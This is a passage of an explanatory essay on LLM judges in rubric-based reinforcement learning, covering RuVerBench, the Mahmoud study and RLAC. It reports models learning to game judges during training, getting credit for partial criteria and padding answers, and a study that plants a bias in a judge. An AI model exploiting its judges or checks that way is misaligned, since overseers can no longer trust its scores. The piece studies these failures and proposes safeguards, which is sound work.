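*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this step with a benchmark called RuVerBench. Each of its 2,458 items contains a long piece of AI work (a research report or the record of a coding session), one criterion, and a human verdict on whether the work meets it. Two groups of people judged every item separately and agreed on 90.4% of them (a kappa of 0.81), and the researchers then settled the disagreements.

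The best model at judging research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 94.7%, and the best at judging coding sessions, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4%. Each score averages a judge's accuracy on criteria the work met and its accuracy on criteria the work didn't meet, so a judge that approved everything would score 50%. People scored 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the coding sessions on the same measure, so the best models are about as reliable as people at this task.

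The task is narrower than marking an essay, because Peng and colleagues first removed criteria that were subjective or impossible to verify. RuVerBench could include "gives a traffic figure and its source", but not "has an engaging opening". The high scores show that models can apply a rubric once someone has removed such subjective or unverifiable criteria.

The judges' main mistakes were accepting work that met only part of a criterion and requiring something that wasn't in the criterion. Asking the same judge three to five times and taking the majority verdict removed some random errors, but further votes hardly helped because the remaining mistakes were consistent.

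The errors of three leading models used as judges overlapped by an average of 16% on research reports and 21% on coding sessions, which Peng and colleagues call surprisingly low. If overlap means the errors that two models share as a proportion of all the errors that either makes, independent errors would overlap by roughly 4% and 7%. The models would then be wrong together about three or four times as often as chance predicts, which fits Kohli's results better than the low overlap suggests.

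### What training does to a small error rate

RuVerBench tests judges on work from models that were not trained on those judges' verdicts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured what happens during training. They trained the same model separately with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a much better one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit and counted how many of these credits a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

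With the weak judge, the share of new credits that the panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The rewards kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. On HealthBench, the model lost a quarter of its gains between steps 200 and 450. The better judge gave much less undeserved credit, though it gave some throughout. The panel rejected 15–21% of its new credits in medicine and 19–28% in science, and the share didn't grow.

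The most common mistake was crediting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. In the essay rubric, this would mean accepting a traffic figure with no source. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

Even a perfect judge can't enforce a criterion that isn't on the list. The essay rubric has no criterion for length, dullness or whether the traffic figure is true. Mahmoud and colleagues found this problem when they used the better judge. Strong models judging with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while those judging without it preferred the answers from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete, but judges rated them as less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The judges without a rubric could have their own biases, but a rubric that lists things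 to include rewards longer answers, which make more claims and so have more chances to be wrong.

### Changing the target

If a model learns to exploit a fixed rubric, the developer can keep changing what the judge looks for. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tried this with short stories. With a fixed rubric, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but the stories did not consistently improve on the original model's. In their new method, a frozen copy of the original model compares stories in pairs on one criterion at a time. Every 100 training steps, they add a new criterion, which gets half the total weight until they add the next one.

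GPT-5.2 preferred the resulting stories to the original model's 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for training on a fixed rubric. Human readers preferred them to the original model's 70.5% of the time, which is better evidence because the readers played no part in the training. But someone wrote the list of criteria in advance, so if the model learns a trick that the list doesn't cover, changing the criteria's weights won't remove it.

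Motwani and colleagues say their work exploits a "generation-verification gap", which they define as a model picking a story from several of its own that is better on average than a single attempt. This is a much weaker claim than "judging is easier than writing". By the best-of-*N* formula, a model meets this definition if its scores correlate positively with quality, even if the correlation is only 0.05. Their test for the gap also used GPT-5.2's verdicts as the ground truth, so it shows that the small model's choices agree with GPT-5.2's.

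Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, replace the list with a second model, the critic. The first model writes a short biography, and the critic names one claim in it that is probably wrong. An outside program checks that claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is wrong, the critic gets the reward, and otherwise the writer does. Both models keep training, so the critic can adapt when the writer's mistakes change.

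This raised the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9%. Training on a check of every fact reached 86.7% but needed 5.7 times as many checks. A human judge gets the same advantage when a critic points to one flaw, because she doesn't have to search for it.

Wu and colleagues tested what the method depends on by changing it in two ways on a smaller model. When they replaced the program's verdicts with random ones, the share of correct facts fell slightly below its level before training. When they stopped training the critic, the share rose to 82.5%, about as high as with a critic in training (81.7%), but partly because the writer made fewer claims. It gave 17.8 correct facts per biography, down from 19.6 before training, compared with 21.6 when the critic was trained too.

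Wu and colleagues tested biographies and computer code, and expect the method to work for stories too. It would probably work for an essay's traffic figures. But no outside program can check a critic's claim that the third paragraph is dull. Another LLM judge would have to decide, and the writer could then learn to exploit that judge's bias.

### Keeping a judge answerable

The five checks described earlier also work on a judge used for training, but a developer has to repeat them as training goes on. In the example with bluffs, a sample of 50 essays from the untrained model has about a 60% chance of containing no bluffs, so a careful test before training would probably miss the judge's one fault. Testing the judge on the model's newest essays is much more likely to reveal it.

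Blind repeats are the easiest safeguard. They reveal noise and, if the developer also reverses the order of some pairs, whether the judge is sensitive to order, as the models in the TASTE study were. They don't detect consistent bias, so a judge that consistently favors invented statistics would still pass.

**Planted items with known answers** can expose that judge. The developer could replace the traffic figures in a sound essay with impressive false ones and see whether the score drops. For about 3,000 medical questions, Gunjal and colleagues paired an answer that practitioners had approved with a deliberately worsened version. Judges of every size picked the better answer more often when they had a rubric. Bowkis and colleagues propose a harder test, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them. *Reproducing, Analyzing,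 and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead plants a known bias in the judge to study how models learn to exploit it during training.

Planted items only test for faults that someone has thought of. A second panel that isn't used in training can reveal others when its scores diverge from the training judge's. Mahmoud and colleagues found such a divergence, and a developer could have used it to stop the medical run near step 200. If the panel were used in training, the model might learn to exploit its biases too.

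**Recorded reasons** let developers find out what went wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues could sort more than 53,000 undeserved credits into types because the judge had explained each verdict. If a judge has to quote the sentence that meets a criterion, anyone can check whether the sentence is there. A judge can still give a plausible reason for a verdict that depended on length, so the developer should also test whether shortening the essay changes the score.

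**Later scoring** means keeping the verdicts and comparing them with what happens. A foundation could record each judge's forecast for every proposal and give more weight to the judges whose forecasts come true. Unlike a human judge, an LLM judge has no reputation to lose, so the developer who chose it has to take responsibility for its verdicts and replace it when they turn out badly. For an essay about a road charge, the later result might be whether the charge reduced congestion. No later event will show whether the essay's opening was funny, but the developer can at least ask new readers whose reactions weren't used in training.
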